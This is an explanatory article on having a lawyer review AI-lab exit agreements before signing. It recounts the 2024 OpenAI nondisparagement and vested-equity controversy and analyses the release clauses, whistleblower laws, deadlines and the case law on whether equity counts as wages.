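# Having a lawyer review AI lab exit agreements before signing

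## The OpenAI exit agreements and where the advice came from

An exit agreement, also called a separation or offboarding agreement, is a contract that an employer offers to a departing employee. Typically the employee gives up the right to sue, and often promises silence as well, in exchange for severance pay. Having a lawyer read such a contract before signing it is ordinary advice in any industry. The advice spread among people who work at AI companies in May 2024, when Vox reporter Kelsey Piper described what happened to staff who left OpenAI. The company had been telling them that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a contract with a lifelong ban on criticising it. Some had a week to decide.

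### What employees owned and what they had to sign

Employees at technology companies take much of their pay as equity, a share in the ownership of the company, which they earn gradually in a process called vesting. In *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, a podcast interview, Patrick McKenzie describes a very common schedule in which nothing vests for the first year, then a quarter of the grant vests at once, and the rest vests month by month over three more years. OpenAI used the same schedule, which appears in its *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract that governed one of the holding companies for its equity. Someone who left thirty months after a grant would have owned 62.5 per cent of it. McKenzie, who used to work at the payments company Stripe, says that people in the industry regard vested equity much as they regard salary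 already in their bank account.

OpenAI employees received equity as "profit participation units". Because OpenAI was a private company, they could not sell the units on a stock exchange. They could sell in a tender offer, in which the company finds buyers and lets current and former employees sell to them. Piper told McKenzie that these offers were in practice the only way to sell, and that OpenAI held them at irregular intervals. Under the Aestas agreement, the manager, itself an OpenAI entity, set the time and price of each tender offer and chose who could take part. Former employees therefore depended on OpenAI both to keep their units in existence and to allow someone to buy them.

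Under the Aestas agreement, a departing holder had 60 days to sign a general release, which is a promise to give up all legal claims against the employer up to the date of signing, including claims the employee does not yet know about. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". If the holder missed the deadline, the units fell to zero, effective from the day of departure, and the holder had to return any payout that the cancellation undid. The termination letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned repeated the 60-day condition and cited the grant agreement that each employee had made when receiving units.

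Anyone who had noticed that condition on joining would have expected to sign a waiver of claims on leaving. The document OpenAI presented was titled "General Release" and contained a waiver. It also contained a nondisparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, which can cover opinions and facts that are already public. A confidentiality clause prohibited disclosing certain information, which here included the terms of the contract. Neither clause had an end date.

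A contract generally does not bind without consideration, the legal term for what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. In OpenAI's release, the only consideration for the employee was keeping the units that had already vested. The employee received no severance and no new grant. As soon as the terms came out, lawyers disputed whether a company can lawfully obtain someone's silence in exchange for something that person already owns.

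OpenAI's agreements stood out more for putting pay that staff had already earned at risk than for requiring silence. Piper said in the interview with McKenzie that companies quite often offer departing staff money in return for a nondisparagement promise, and that she did not think the story would have drawn so much attention had OpenAI done only that. A well-paid AI researcher can turn down six months' severance and find another job, but it is much harder to give up several years of pay that they have already earned and think of as theirs.

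### Kokotajlo's refusal and the Vox reports

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in the spring of 2024, after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in every area). He did not sign the exit agreement. TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo said it was hard to value but probably came to about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He said he refused because he wanted to remain able to criticise the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. The confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he was hired stayed in force, but he avoided taking on new ones.

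Some employees who left OpenAI before Kokotajlo did not sign, although people sometimes tell the story as though all of them had. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from around the start of June 2024 that tried to list former staff and work out who was still bound, estimated that more than 500 people may have signed, but several others said they had not. Some of them never faced the same choice as Kokotajlo. One had left before the first vesting date and had no units to lose, and others may never have received the document. Kokotajlo's case stands out because he had a great deal to lose and because he could talk about it afterwards, whereas those who signed had promised not to disclose the terms.

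His account became part of the first Vox report, on 17 May 2024. That week Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for the safety of future, more powerful systems, had both resigned, and outsiders were wondering why former employees said so little. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, offered the exit agreement, which she had seen, as an explanation. It forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for life, and by her account even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. After publication an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources close to the company regarded this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the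 spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded publicly the next day. He confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said that OpenAI had never used it, and called the matter one of the few times he had been embarrassed while running the company. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a fuller account in a message that leaked. He wrote that the provision dated from 2019, that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier, and that he was responsible for the delay. The date fits what one former employee reported in the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. This person had worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was still only a nonprofit and gave out no equity, and said that the exit agreement already contained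 a nondisparagement promise but no threat to take anything away.

On 22 May Vox published the documents, and the signatures made both explanations harder to accept. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed the termination letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman's name appeared three times on the signature page of the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023.

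Altman may have signed the company agreement without reading the release condition, since it is on page 51 of a dense document and chief executives do sign such documents on their lawyers' word. Kwon is much less likely to have missed the condition, because the letter he signed as general counsel, the company's senior lawyer, is short and states it in one plain sentence. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge. Kwon replied with an apology for the distress caused and did not answer directly.

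### The deadline and the second threat

OpenAI's termination letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but under the release itself the offer expired after seven days. Vox reviewed two cases in which the seven-day deadline applied. It pointed out that a week left little time to find outside counsel for a long, complex contract with possibly millions of dollars at stake.

One employee asked for another week to go through the documents, and a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". A second asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Vox asked four specialists in employment and labour law about that last claim. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested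 equity "egregious and unusual". Despite the short deadline, anyone who signed OpenAI's release acknowledged having been advised to consult a lawyer.

Most people gave in, according to Vox, but a former employee declined to sign the first set of papers and went to a lawyer. In the next set, OpenAI dropped the warning that it might cancel his units. Instead, it told him that if he did not sign, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events", or in any other opportunity to sell the company might arrange.

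For someone holding units in a private company, these two threats are nearly equivalent. Units that the owner can never sell are worth little, at least until the company pays out profits or lists on a stock exchange, and Piper saw no timetable for a listing. But the new wording let OpenAI shut a former employee out of every sale and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, as Altman did on 18 May. The Aestas agreement already allowed this exclusion, because it let the manager choose who took part in tender offers. When Vox asked whether OpenAI had used this tactic or planned to, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they now worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. That reply covers people who join competitors, but not people who refuse to sign. Vox could not establish who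 had authorised the threat.

This is the best-documented early case of someone at OpenAI taking legal advice before signing, and the result was mixed. He kept his units, and the company dropped the more drastic of its two positions, but within one exchange of letters it had found another way to pressure him.

Not everyone who signed did so out of fear. A former employee who signed, and sold all their units the year before the story broke, wrote under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that it had probably never occurred to them that OpenAI could take the equity back or block a sale. They had also assumed that the nondisparagement clause could not cover true and reasonable criticism, because that reading seemed absurd. They learned later, from legal advice, that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. This person felt no pressure to sign, but a lawyer would still have been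 useful to explain what the papers might mean.

### Who told people to see a lawyer

The advice appeared in public on 18 May 2024, within a day of the first Vox report, when a lawyer writing as Vilfredo's Ghost posted *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about risks from AI. The lawyer was not licensed in California, had not seen the contracts, and warned that some peculiarity of California law might invalidate the whole analysis. Still, the post argued that the silence terms were probably unenforceable. Employees had agreed on joining to sign a "general release", which in ordinary legal usage does not include a promise never to criticise anyone. OpenAI also could not add that promise when an employee left without giving something new in return, because the vested units already belonged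 to the employee.

Vilfredo's Ghost saw two ways this could fail. The joining papers might define "general release" in some unusual way, or OpenAI might add a sweetener, such as a mutual nondisparagement clause, under which company and employee each promise not to criticise the other. The documents Vox published four days later show that the standard release offered no sweetener. They are less clear on the definition. The Aestas agreement calls for a release of claims, which supports the ordinary reading, but it also requires the release's "form and substance" to be acceptable to the company, and OpenAI could try to argue that this wording let it demand much more.

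The post advised people to consult a lawyer before signing. Those who had already signed might be stuck, but people who were still thinking of leaving, or who had left without signing, could probably keep both their units and their freedom to speak if they got advice first. Much of the later advice rests on the same point, that a lawyer can do far more before a contract is signed than after.

Readers of *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* then discussed what legal help would cost. One guessed the low thousands of dollars, assuming a few hours' work at a few hundred dollars an hour. Another offered to fund a good plan. A third did not see the point of free counsel, since former OpenAI staff could afford their own lawyers and firms were probably approaching them already. Someone replied that many people sign such agreements and don't challenge them because they want a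 quiet life, and that a public legal opinion might persuade some of them that they could talk. Matt Bruenig, an American labour lawyer, offered his services, and others offered to pay for anyone affected to consult a lawyer.

The sceptic was probably right about money, since a few thousand dollars is small beside the roughly $2 million that Kokotajlo stood to lose. But OpenAI's departing employees lacked time. They also may not have suspected that they needed a lawyer, because the papers had a routine-sounding title and came from colleagues they had worked with for years.

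Piper helped spread the advice indirectly. In print, she described the obstacles to getting counsel but did not tell anyone to get it. In her interview with McKenzie, she went further and described how the most effective former employees had dealt with OpenAI. When the company suggested a phone call, they asked to keep the discussion in email. They named the clauses they objected to, said they did not believe they were obliged to accept them, and offered to sign at once if the company sent a version without them. McKenzie did mention asking a "competent employment lawyer", but about the narrower question of whether an employee may copy a personal email address into correspondence with the personnel department to keep a record of it.

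Piper used "effective" to mean that these people got written proof of what OpenAI was doing, which later helped bring about the apology and the policy change. She did not say how many of them had a lawyer, or whether any of them got the clauses removed at the time.

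## What a lawyer looks for in the exit papers

### The file to bring

A lawyer who sees only the release can explain what the employee would give up, but not what the employee already owns or has promised. That information is in older papers. The termination letter that OpenAI used in 2024 names several, including the employee's unit grant agreements and the company agreements of two holding companies, Aestas and Aestas Management Company. OpenAI also attached to the release the confidentiality and inventions agreement that each employee had signed on joining. The employee should bring the lawyer all of these, plus the offer letter, the termination letter and the draft release. A statement of holdings and any emails in which the company explained what it wanted are also useful. All this is easiest to collect before the last day of work, but the employee should take only their own contracts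 and correspondence about them, not internal documents.

OpenAI's release is hard to understand without the related documents. Under clause 1, the employee keeps vested units "pursuant to the terms of the applicable Unit Grant Agreements", so the value of that promise depends on what those agreements let the company do to the units later. The termination letter classed each departing employee as a "Withdrawn Member", a status that only the company agreements define. Whether the employee had to sign this particular release depended on what sort of release the grant agreement required.

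### Claims and equity

Clause 1 gives the employee nothing beyond the vested units, and in clause 2 the employee accepts that they have no right to any other OpenAI equity. If the company has miscounted the units, the employee may have signed away the difference. A lawyer would ask for the agreement to state the exact number of units and for the company to promise not to cancel them or exclude the employee from tender offers.

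The general release in clause 6 covers claims including discrimination, unpaid bonuses, fraud, defamation, retaliation and whistleblowing. It excludes claims that nobody can legally waive, such as workers' compensation. Someone who has no quarrel with the company may lose nothing by signing, but someone whose manager blocked a promotion after a safety complaint may be giving up a valuable claim. A lawyer will therefore ask about the whole period of employment, not only about the papers.

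OpenAI gave up no claims of its own in the release, so it could still have sued the employee over, say, a file left on a home computer. A lawyer would usually ask for a mutual release. They would also try to exclude from the employee's release any rights under the equity agreements, and any right to have the company pay the employee's legal costs if an outsider sues over work done there.

In clause 7 the employee waives the protection of section 1542 of the California Civil Code. Under that section, a general release does not normally cover claims that the employee did not know or suspect existed, if knowing about them would have materially affected the settlement. Suppose a former employee learns a year later that the company underpaid a whole group of staff. Without the waiver they could argue that their claim survived the release, but having signed it they have probably lost the claim.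 Such waivers are routine in California and few companies will drop one altogether, so a lawyer would more often ask for exceptions, most obviously for fraud and the equity itself.

In clause 9, the employee states that they signed voluntarily, understood the terms, and either had a lawyer or chose not to have one. This helps the company either way, because it can produce the statement if the employee later argues that they signed under pressure or did not understand the terms. The best remedy is to get legal advice before signing, so that the statement is true, and to ask for more time if the deadline (seven days, in OpenAI's case) is too short. A lawyer may also strike the words about duress if the company has threatened the employee's equity.

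### Silence

Clause 10 requires the employee to keep the terms secret but makes an exception for their attorney, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, so even someone who has already signed can take the agreement to a lawyer. But if a parent or an accountant then talks, the employee is liable. The secrecy can also continue after the nondisparagement promise ends. One former employee, commenting under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, was released from the promise by email but had to write back for permission to mention that it had existed. A lawyer would try to limit the secrecy to any sum of money, and would at least want the employee to be free to tell a new employer or the public that they are under a nondisparagement clause. Such a clause is a conflict of interest for someone who goes on to evaluate or regulate AI companies, and others need to know about it.

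Clause 12 covers "proprietary information". The employee had already promised to protect such information on joining, but the release adds its own definition, which includes policies, staffing, practices, contract provisions and even "philosophies". The clause forbids disclosing "anything relating to" any of this without written consent from the chief operating officer, and has no express exception for information that has since become public. Signing may therefore widen the employee's duty. The simple edit is to delete the definition and refer back to the original agreement. If the company refuses, a lawyer would ask for exceptions for public information and for the general skill and knowledge that any researcher takes to the next job.

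Clause 14 contains the nondisparagement promise. It bars the employee from making disparaging or derogatory statements, even true ones, to any third party about OpenAI or a long list of others that includes its officers, affiliates and equity holders. The clause covers only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so a former employee could argue that a careful paper on safety is not calculated to do that. The argument might well succeed, but the person making it would already be in a legal dispute with OpenAI. A lawyer would ask the company to delete the promise. If it refuses, the lawyer could ask it to limit the promise to statements the speaker knows to be false, end it after a year, or add an exception for safety concerns.

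Clause 14 also contains a promise "not to interfere with OpenAI's relationship with" its current or prospective employees, suppliers, investors and others. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post by non-lawyers, read the two promises together as a ban on any action that might damage the company's finances or reputation, which would include much AI regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of these agreements, replied that the noninterference promise only barred taking away the company's business relationships. The post then added a note that he might be right.

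Hilton's reading is closer to how lawyers commonly use the word "interfere", and closer to the text, which protects particular relationships rather than the company's value in general. But the clause isn't limited to poaching. A former employee who advised a friend against taking a job at OpenAI, or told an investor that its safety work was poor, would have reason to worry. A lawyer would cut the promise or replace it with a narrow one against using trade secrets to win over customers or staff.

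### What happens after a breach

The promises of silence matter more because the penalties for breaking them are heavy. Under clause 11, the employee is liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. The clause also lets OpenAI recover its legal fees and take back anything it gave under the agreement, which here means the vested equity. A lawyer would first strike OpenAI's right to take back the equity, then ask for a cap on damages and for written notice of any breach, with a chance to correct it.

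Clause 11 also refers to "non-competition" obligations "set forth in this Agreement", but the release contains none. The phrase may be left over from a template. Faegre Drinker's *New California Laws for 2026 and Beyond* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, notes that California law can void contracts that stop people from competing after they leave a job. But a worried reader could still take the phrase as a reason to turn down a job at a rival, so a lawyer would delete it.

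A company's reassurance offers little protection unless it is in the contract. In clause 16 both sides state that they have not relied on anything outside the written text, and clause 19 allows amendments only in writing signed by both. One of the former employees whom OpenAI later released by email said the email's legal status was unclear because only the company had agreed to it in writing. If someone in personnel says by phone that OpenAI would never sue over honest criticism, the employee should ask to have that promise written into the release. Clause 19 also replaces earlier agreements on the same subject, except those on confidentiality and inventions, so a lawyer would check the offer letter for promises the employee might lose.

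Under clause 20, disputes go to private arbitration in San Francisco, and both sides give up a judge and jury. They split the arbitrator's costs equally, and the loser pays the winner's legal fees. Clause 21 repeats the fee rule for any action to enforce the agreement. These terms apply equally to both sides but are riskier for the former employee, who could owe more in fees than they earn in a year if they lost a case over a blog post. The same loss would be a minor expense for OpenAI. A lawyer would ask that the company pay the arbitrator and that each side pay its own lawyers.

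Few companies will accept every edit, so for someone who mainly wants to stay free to speak, clauses 14, 11 and 10 deserve most of the effort. Signing and counting on a court to throw out the bad parts later is risky, because under clause 18 the rest of the agreement stands if a court strikes down one provision. A former employee could defeat the nondisparagement promise and still have released every claim.

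### What the clauses cannot forbid

A release may appear to prohibit things that no private contract can prohibit. The clearest case is reporting to a government agency. Clause 5 of OpenAI's release acknowledged that the employee could still file charges with any state or federal agency and take part in its investigations, but it also required the employee to give up any money that might result.

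That waiver is a problem under Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices investment markets. Since 2011 the rule has forbidden anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including through a confidentiality agreement. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases, and it treats a contract that makes them give up this award as an impediment, even if the contract lets them report. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements of this kind. Whistleblowers raised the same issue about OpenAI in a complaint to the SEC in 2024. In clause 20 of the release, the employee gives up only recovery "from OpenAI", which would not affect an SEC award, but the waiver in clause 5 is wider. A lawyer would add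 a sentence preserving all government awards and make sure that the duty in clause 14 to notify OpenAI of any court or agency order does not apply to a confidential investigation.

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 case about a Michigan hospital, the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer breaks this law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and nondisparagement terms. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital the next year without endorsing the Board's wider reasoning. The Board often reverses such rulings when its majority changes, so a lawyer needs to check whether the ruling still applies on the day of signing. Even if it does, it doesn't protect supervisors or managers, who include many senior people at AI companies. It also may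 not protect a public warning about a dangerous model, since the warning may have nothing to do with working conditions.

California goes further for speech about unlawful acts in the workplace. Under section 12964.5 of its Government Code, a separation agreement may not stop anyone from discussing such acts, which include harassment, discrimination and any other conduct that the employee reasonably believes to be illegal. A nondisparagement clause must include a sentence saying so. OpenAI's release had exceptions for sexual harassment and abuse and for rights under the labour act, but it lacked this general sentence. A lawyer who noticed the omission would have had a strong argument for reopening clause 14. The protection is unusual because it covers talking to anyone, including a journalist, but it applies only to unlawful acts.

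SB 53, the frontier AI law that California Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers some conduct that breaks no law. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, bars AI developers from using a contract to prevent certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. Those employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the problem. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

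When nobody has broken a law, only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can report such a danger under SB 53. LawAI thinks this probably includes most staff whose work relates to safety, but a court may have to decide. The law does not cover contractors at all. Any employee may report a breach of SB 53, such as a large developer publishing materially false statements about its safety practices. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which LawAI considers far too little to deter one with revenue above $500 million. A whistleblower can also sue for damages.

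In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader rule, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, single out its provision that no contract can waive these rights. They think courts might already refuse to enforce a broad secrecy agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but point out that the threat of a lawsuit can still silence people. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That August, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, urged Congress to strengthen the proposal. Congress had not finished the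 defence bill at the start of December. Three other frontier AI bills had also been proposed by then, and according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none would override stronger state laws.

Even if the federal bill passed, it would protect only people who report to the government or inside the company, and not, Bullock and Arnold note, those who go to the media or watchdog groups. LawAI finds no explicit protection for public disclosure in SB 53, even when the danger is imminent. Suppose a company finds that its new model is good at planning cyberattacks, reports this honestly, and releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are weak. It may have broken no law. A former employee could perhaps take the matter to the Attorney General. But if they published an article calling the release reckless, using only public facts, none of these laws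 would clearly protect them, and under clause 14 OpenAI could have accused them of breach. This is the kind of speech that people who leave AI companies over safety most often want to keep, and they can protect it only by getting the clause changed or by not signing.

### Promises made on joining

Employees who refuse to sign still can't publish what they saw at work, because the confidentiality duties they accepted on joining continue, as Kokotajlo's did. A former OpenAI employee with ties to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thought that these duties discouraged criticism more than the nondisparagement clause did. The duties already covered anything learned inside the company, so the clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. A lawyer can explain what the older agreement covers, which is often more useful to a departing researcher than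 any edit to the release.

The papers from an employee's first day may also contain a nondisparagement clause. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some staff at Google DeepMind's London office have employment contracts that bar them from criticising Google even after they leave. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many had accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job, and that dozens joined an internal discussion group about it. These staff could refuse to sign any exit papers and still be bound by the clause.

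Google says it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). It has not updated the older contracts, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, and staff want the wording removed from those too. One of them told the Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

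Google may well mean what it says, but it can change its policy of not enforcing the clause, and a cautious person will keep obeying the clause while it is still in the contract. British whistleblowing law would override the clause for some disclosures, including certain warnings about danger to health or safety, though the conditions for going to the press are strict. British law also requires independent advice before a departing employee can sign away most statutory employment claims in a settlement agreement. It doesn't require advice before someone signs a contract on being hired, when they are probably least inclined to pay a lawyer to read it.

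## Deadlines, vested equity and the choice to sign, negotiate or refuse

OpenAI's papers made the decision about what to do with the release look more urgent than it was. Missing the release's seven-day deadline ended only that offer, and the company could still send another. The equity was at risk only if the employee reached the grant's 60-day limit without signing a release. Someone who read the two papers quickly could easily assume the equity disappeared after a week.

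### How much time the law gives

Section 12964.5 of the California Government Code requires an employer that offers a separation agreement to tell the employee that they have a right to consult a lawyer, and to give them a reasonable time of at least five business days to do so. This minimum has covered workers of every age since 2022, according to the law firm AALRR's summary, *California's SB 331 New Restrictions on Employee Separation Agreements*. An employee can sign sooner, but the employer may not induce them to by fraud, by threatening to withdraw the offer early, or by giving better terms to people who sign quickly.

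The statute makes a ban on discussing unlawful acts unenforceable, but it has no similar rule for an agreement with too short a deadline. Someone who had only two days could use that as evidence that they did not sign freely, but could not assume that the contract was void.

Federal law gives people aged 40 or over more time, but only when they waive claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements* sets out the rules. The employee gets at least 21 days to consider the offer, or 45 if the employer is making it to a group, and a material change to the final offer restarts the 21 days. After signing, the employee has seven days to revoke, and neither side can waive this period. The employer must also offer something beyond what it already owes. If it breaks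 any of these rules, the waiver of age claims is invalid, and the employer cannot fix it with a later letter.

The rest of the contract, including any promise of silence, may still be binding. Signing before the deadline can also count against the employee. Constangy's *Age law saves employer in lawsuit having zero to do with age* describes a worker who had 45 days to decide but signed early, apparently without seeing a lawyer, and lost a lawsuit unrelated to age partly for that reason.

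OpenAI's release waived claims under the age discrimination law, but it allowed seven days to sign and stated no right to revoke. OpenAI may have had another version for older staff. If it gave this one to a 45-year-old, the waiver of age claims would almost certainly have been invalid, but the employee would still have had to challenge the nondisparagement clause separately.

Suppose someone's job ends on a Monday and the release arrives the same day. Five business days later is the following Monday, which is also the seventh calendar day. OpenAI's seven-day deadline therefore exactly met California's minimum, but a public holiday that week would have made it a day too short. When that deadline expires, 53 of the grant's 60 days remain. A 45-year-old could take the full 21 days, sign, wait out the seven-day revocation period, and still have 32 days left. The employee should check when the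 60 days start, though, because they may run from the last day of work even if the papers arrive two weeks later.

At an assumed $600 an hour, a lawyer would charge $2,400 for a four-hour review of the papers. Gazetteer SF put Kokotajlo's equity at about $1.7 million, a little below TIME's figure, so the review would have cost him 0.14 per cent of that equity. It would have been worth the fee if it raised his chance of keeping the equity by one in 700. Negotiation takes longer, but twenty hours would still cost only 0.7 per cent of the equity.

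### Can a company put conditions on vested equity?

The law sometimes allows a company to attach conditions to equity that someone has already earned, although people who give this advice often say it cannot. There are two good arguments behind their claim.

Vilfredo's Ghost argued that the agreement lacked consideration because OpenAI gave nothing new in return for silence. Nolo's *Should You Sign a Release When You Lose Your Job?*, a guide for employees, takes the same view of releases in general and adds that a company cannot withhold what someone has earned until they sign.

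OpenAI could argue that the employee never owned the units outright, because the grant required a release from the start. That is a reasonable defence of the release of claims, but a much weaker one of the nondisparagement clause, which releases nothing. To justify that clause, OpenAI would have to rely on an unusual definition of "general release" or on the loose wording about the release's "form and substance". California law implies a duty of good faith in contracts, which should limit how far a company can stretch such wording.

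If an exit agreement gives the employee nothing new in return for signing, the employer can fix that at little cost. Courts seldom ask whether an exchange was fair, so $1,000 or a mutual nondisparagement clause might be enough. An employee who objects to the first draft and receives a second with a small new benefit should read the second more carefully, because it may be binding even if the first would not have been.

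The other argument is that vested equity counts as wages. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented former OpenAI staff without charge, made this argument to Gazetteer SF in June 2024. Under section 206.5 of the California Labor Code, an employer may not require someone to release a claim to wages that are due unless it has paid those wages. A release obtained in breach of this rule is void, and requiring it is a misdemeanor. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), written by lawyers who advise employers, warns that making a bonus or other deferred pay depend on a release "can backfire in California".

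There is an exception for real disputes about what the employer owes. In *Chindarah v. Pick Up Stix, Inc.* (2009), a California Court of Appeal case, the trial court had upheld releases because the employer showed a good-faith dispute over how it had classified its staff. OpenAI could dispute that the units were wages, but it could hardly dispute that they had vested, since it told people in its own letter to look up their holdings.

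The ruling that best supports Lessig's side is the California Supreme Court's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5 per cent of his pay in discounted company stock, which he would forfeit if he resigned within two years. He resigned early and sued. The court agreed that restricted stock is a wage, and Sanford Heisler (2021), a firm that represents employees, cites the case for that point. But Schachter lost because the court held that employees earn incentive pay only when they meet the plan's conditions, and he had not stayed long enough.

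Both sides could use that reasoning. A departing OpenAI employee could argue that they had earned the units by meeting the vesting schedule, and OpenAI could reply that signing a release was one more condition. I think most lawyers would agree that the employee has the stronger argument. Otherwise, any employer could escape section 206.5 by writing a release into its pay plan, and the Labor Code forbids private agreements that set aside its wage rules.

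The leading case against the employee is the Ninth Circuit's *International Business Machines Corporation v. Bajorek* (1999). An IBM executive had agreed to repay his gains from stock options if he joined a competitor within six months. He made $928,538.74 from the options and went straight to a competitor. The federal appeals court held that options are not wages, because the Labor Code defines wages as "amounts" and an option is only a right to buy shares at a set price. It also upheld the restriction on working for a competitor, but that part of the decision is no longer safe to rely on. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022) explains that the California Supreme Court later rejected the reading of state law behind it.

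In April 2024, two months before Lessig's interview, the California Court of Appeal adopted the earlier ruling on wages for stock options in *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024). The court also played down *Schachter*, noting that Citigroup had never disputed that restricted stock was a wage.

None of these cases involved units like OpenAI's. Lessig called them "options", which after *Shah* is the least helpful word for his argument. The units look more like restricted stock, because the holder already has them and doesn't need to buy anything. The Ninth Circuit also accepted that profit sharing is ordinarily an ascertainable amount, paid under a formula for past work, but an OpenAI employee could not calculate what a unit was worth on the day they left. The wages argument is good enough to put in a letter to the company, but it would be risky to stake most of a family's savings on it.

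An employee whose cancelled equity doesn't count as wages can still sue for breach of contract, as Gautam Shah did. Skillz, a mobile gaming company, fired him in January 2018, two days after he forwarded a confidential report to his personal email, and cancelled all his options. A jury found that Skillz had broken its contracts with him. The appeal court set his damages at $6,694,000, based on the share price after the company went public, when the stock was worth far more than when he was fired. The award is encouraging for anyone whose employer cancels equity in a growing company, but the appeal ended more than six years after Shah was fired, and because the options were not wages, he could not pursue punitive damages or his legal fees.

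### Owning equity and being able to sell it

Even if an employee had won either argument, OpenAI could still have carried out its second threat, to exclude them from tender offers, because a rule against cancelling equity does not require a private company to arrange a share sale or to invite everyone to it.

Former staff have since been able to sell shares on a large scale. In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Outside investors had bought employees' shares in earlier rounds, including a $6.6 billion sale in October 2025. 李's *IPO前再套现* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 without setting a date. The listing may slip to 2027, according to Сарычева's *OpenAI выкупила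 акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*.

A listing would let former employees sell without an invitation, usually after a waiting period (six months at Skillz). Until then, they depend largely on sales that the company organises. The August sale shows that OpenAI lets people sell after they leave, but not whether it could exclude a particular critic. Someone leaving now should ask for the current equity terms and a written promise that they can take part in future sales on the same terms as everyone else.

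### The choices

An employee loses almost nothing by asking for more time. The EEOC advises employees to make the request in writing and treats being rushed as a warning sign. The employee can cite the 60 days in the grant and ask the company to confirm a new deadline for the offer. OpenAI refused such requests in 2024, but a written refusal is useful evidence if the employee later has to show they had no real chance to get advice.

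An employee can ask for changes by having a lawyer send back a marked copy with the worst clauses struck out. In contract law a counter-offer normally ends the original offer, so an employee who might still accept the first version should present the edits as a request and say that they are still considering the original offer. Signing an altered copy does not by itself put the release into effect, because clause 24 requires both sides to sign.

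Asking for a mutual non-disparagement clause, in which the company also promises not to disparage the employee, suits someone who wants to leave quietly and worries about what the company will tell future employers. It is a poor choice for someone who wants to criticise the company, because they would still be promising not to, and the company's promise might supply the consideration (something of value given in return) that the original agreement lacked, which could make their promise enforceable.

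Some former OpenAI staff offered to sign at once if the company removed the clauses they objected to. A lawyer can go further and draft a plain release that gives up only legal claims, with an exception for the equity itself. The employee should sign and deliver it well before day 60 and keep proof of delivery. The company may reject it as unacceptable, but the employee can then argue that they did what the grant required. The drawback is that they may give up valuable claims if the company accepts.

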